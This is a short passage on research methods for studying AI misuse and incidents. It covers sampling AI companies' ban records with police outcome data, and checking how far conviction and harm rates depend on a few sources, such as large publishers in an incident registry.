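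Researchers could also start from AI companies' records. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends working with organisations that deploy AI, because their internal data can supply denominators that public databases lack. For misuse, a company could let researchers sample its serious bans at random, and police could add whether each user was identified, charged or convicted. The researchers should draw the sample themselves, since a company might prefer to share cases that make it look good. The sample would still miss people who ran a model on their own computers.

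Researchers can test how much their results depend on a few sources. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, 24 per cent of the main group of records involved real harm, but the figure rose to 40 per cent when records from the ten largest publishers were excluded. A study of AI misuse could calculate its conviction rate with and without prosecutors' press releases, and again with and without threat reports. A large change would show that the rate depends heavily on where the cases came from, although it would not show which version is closest to the truth.
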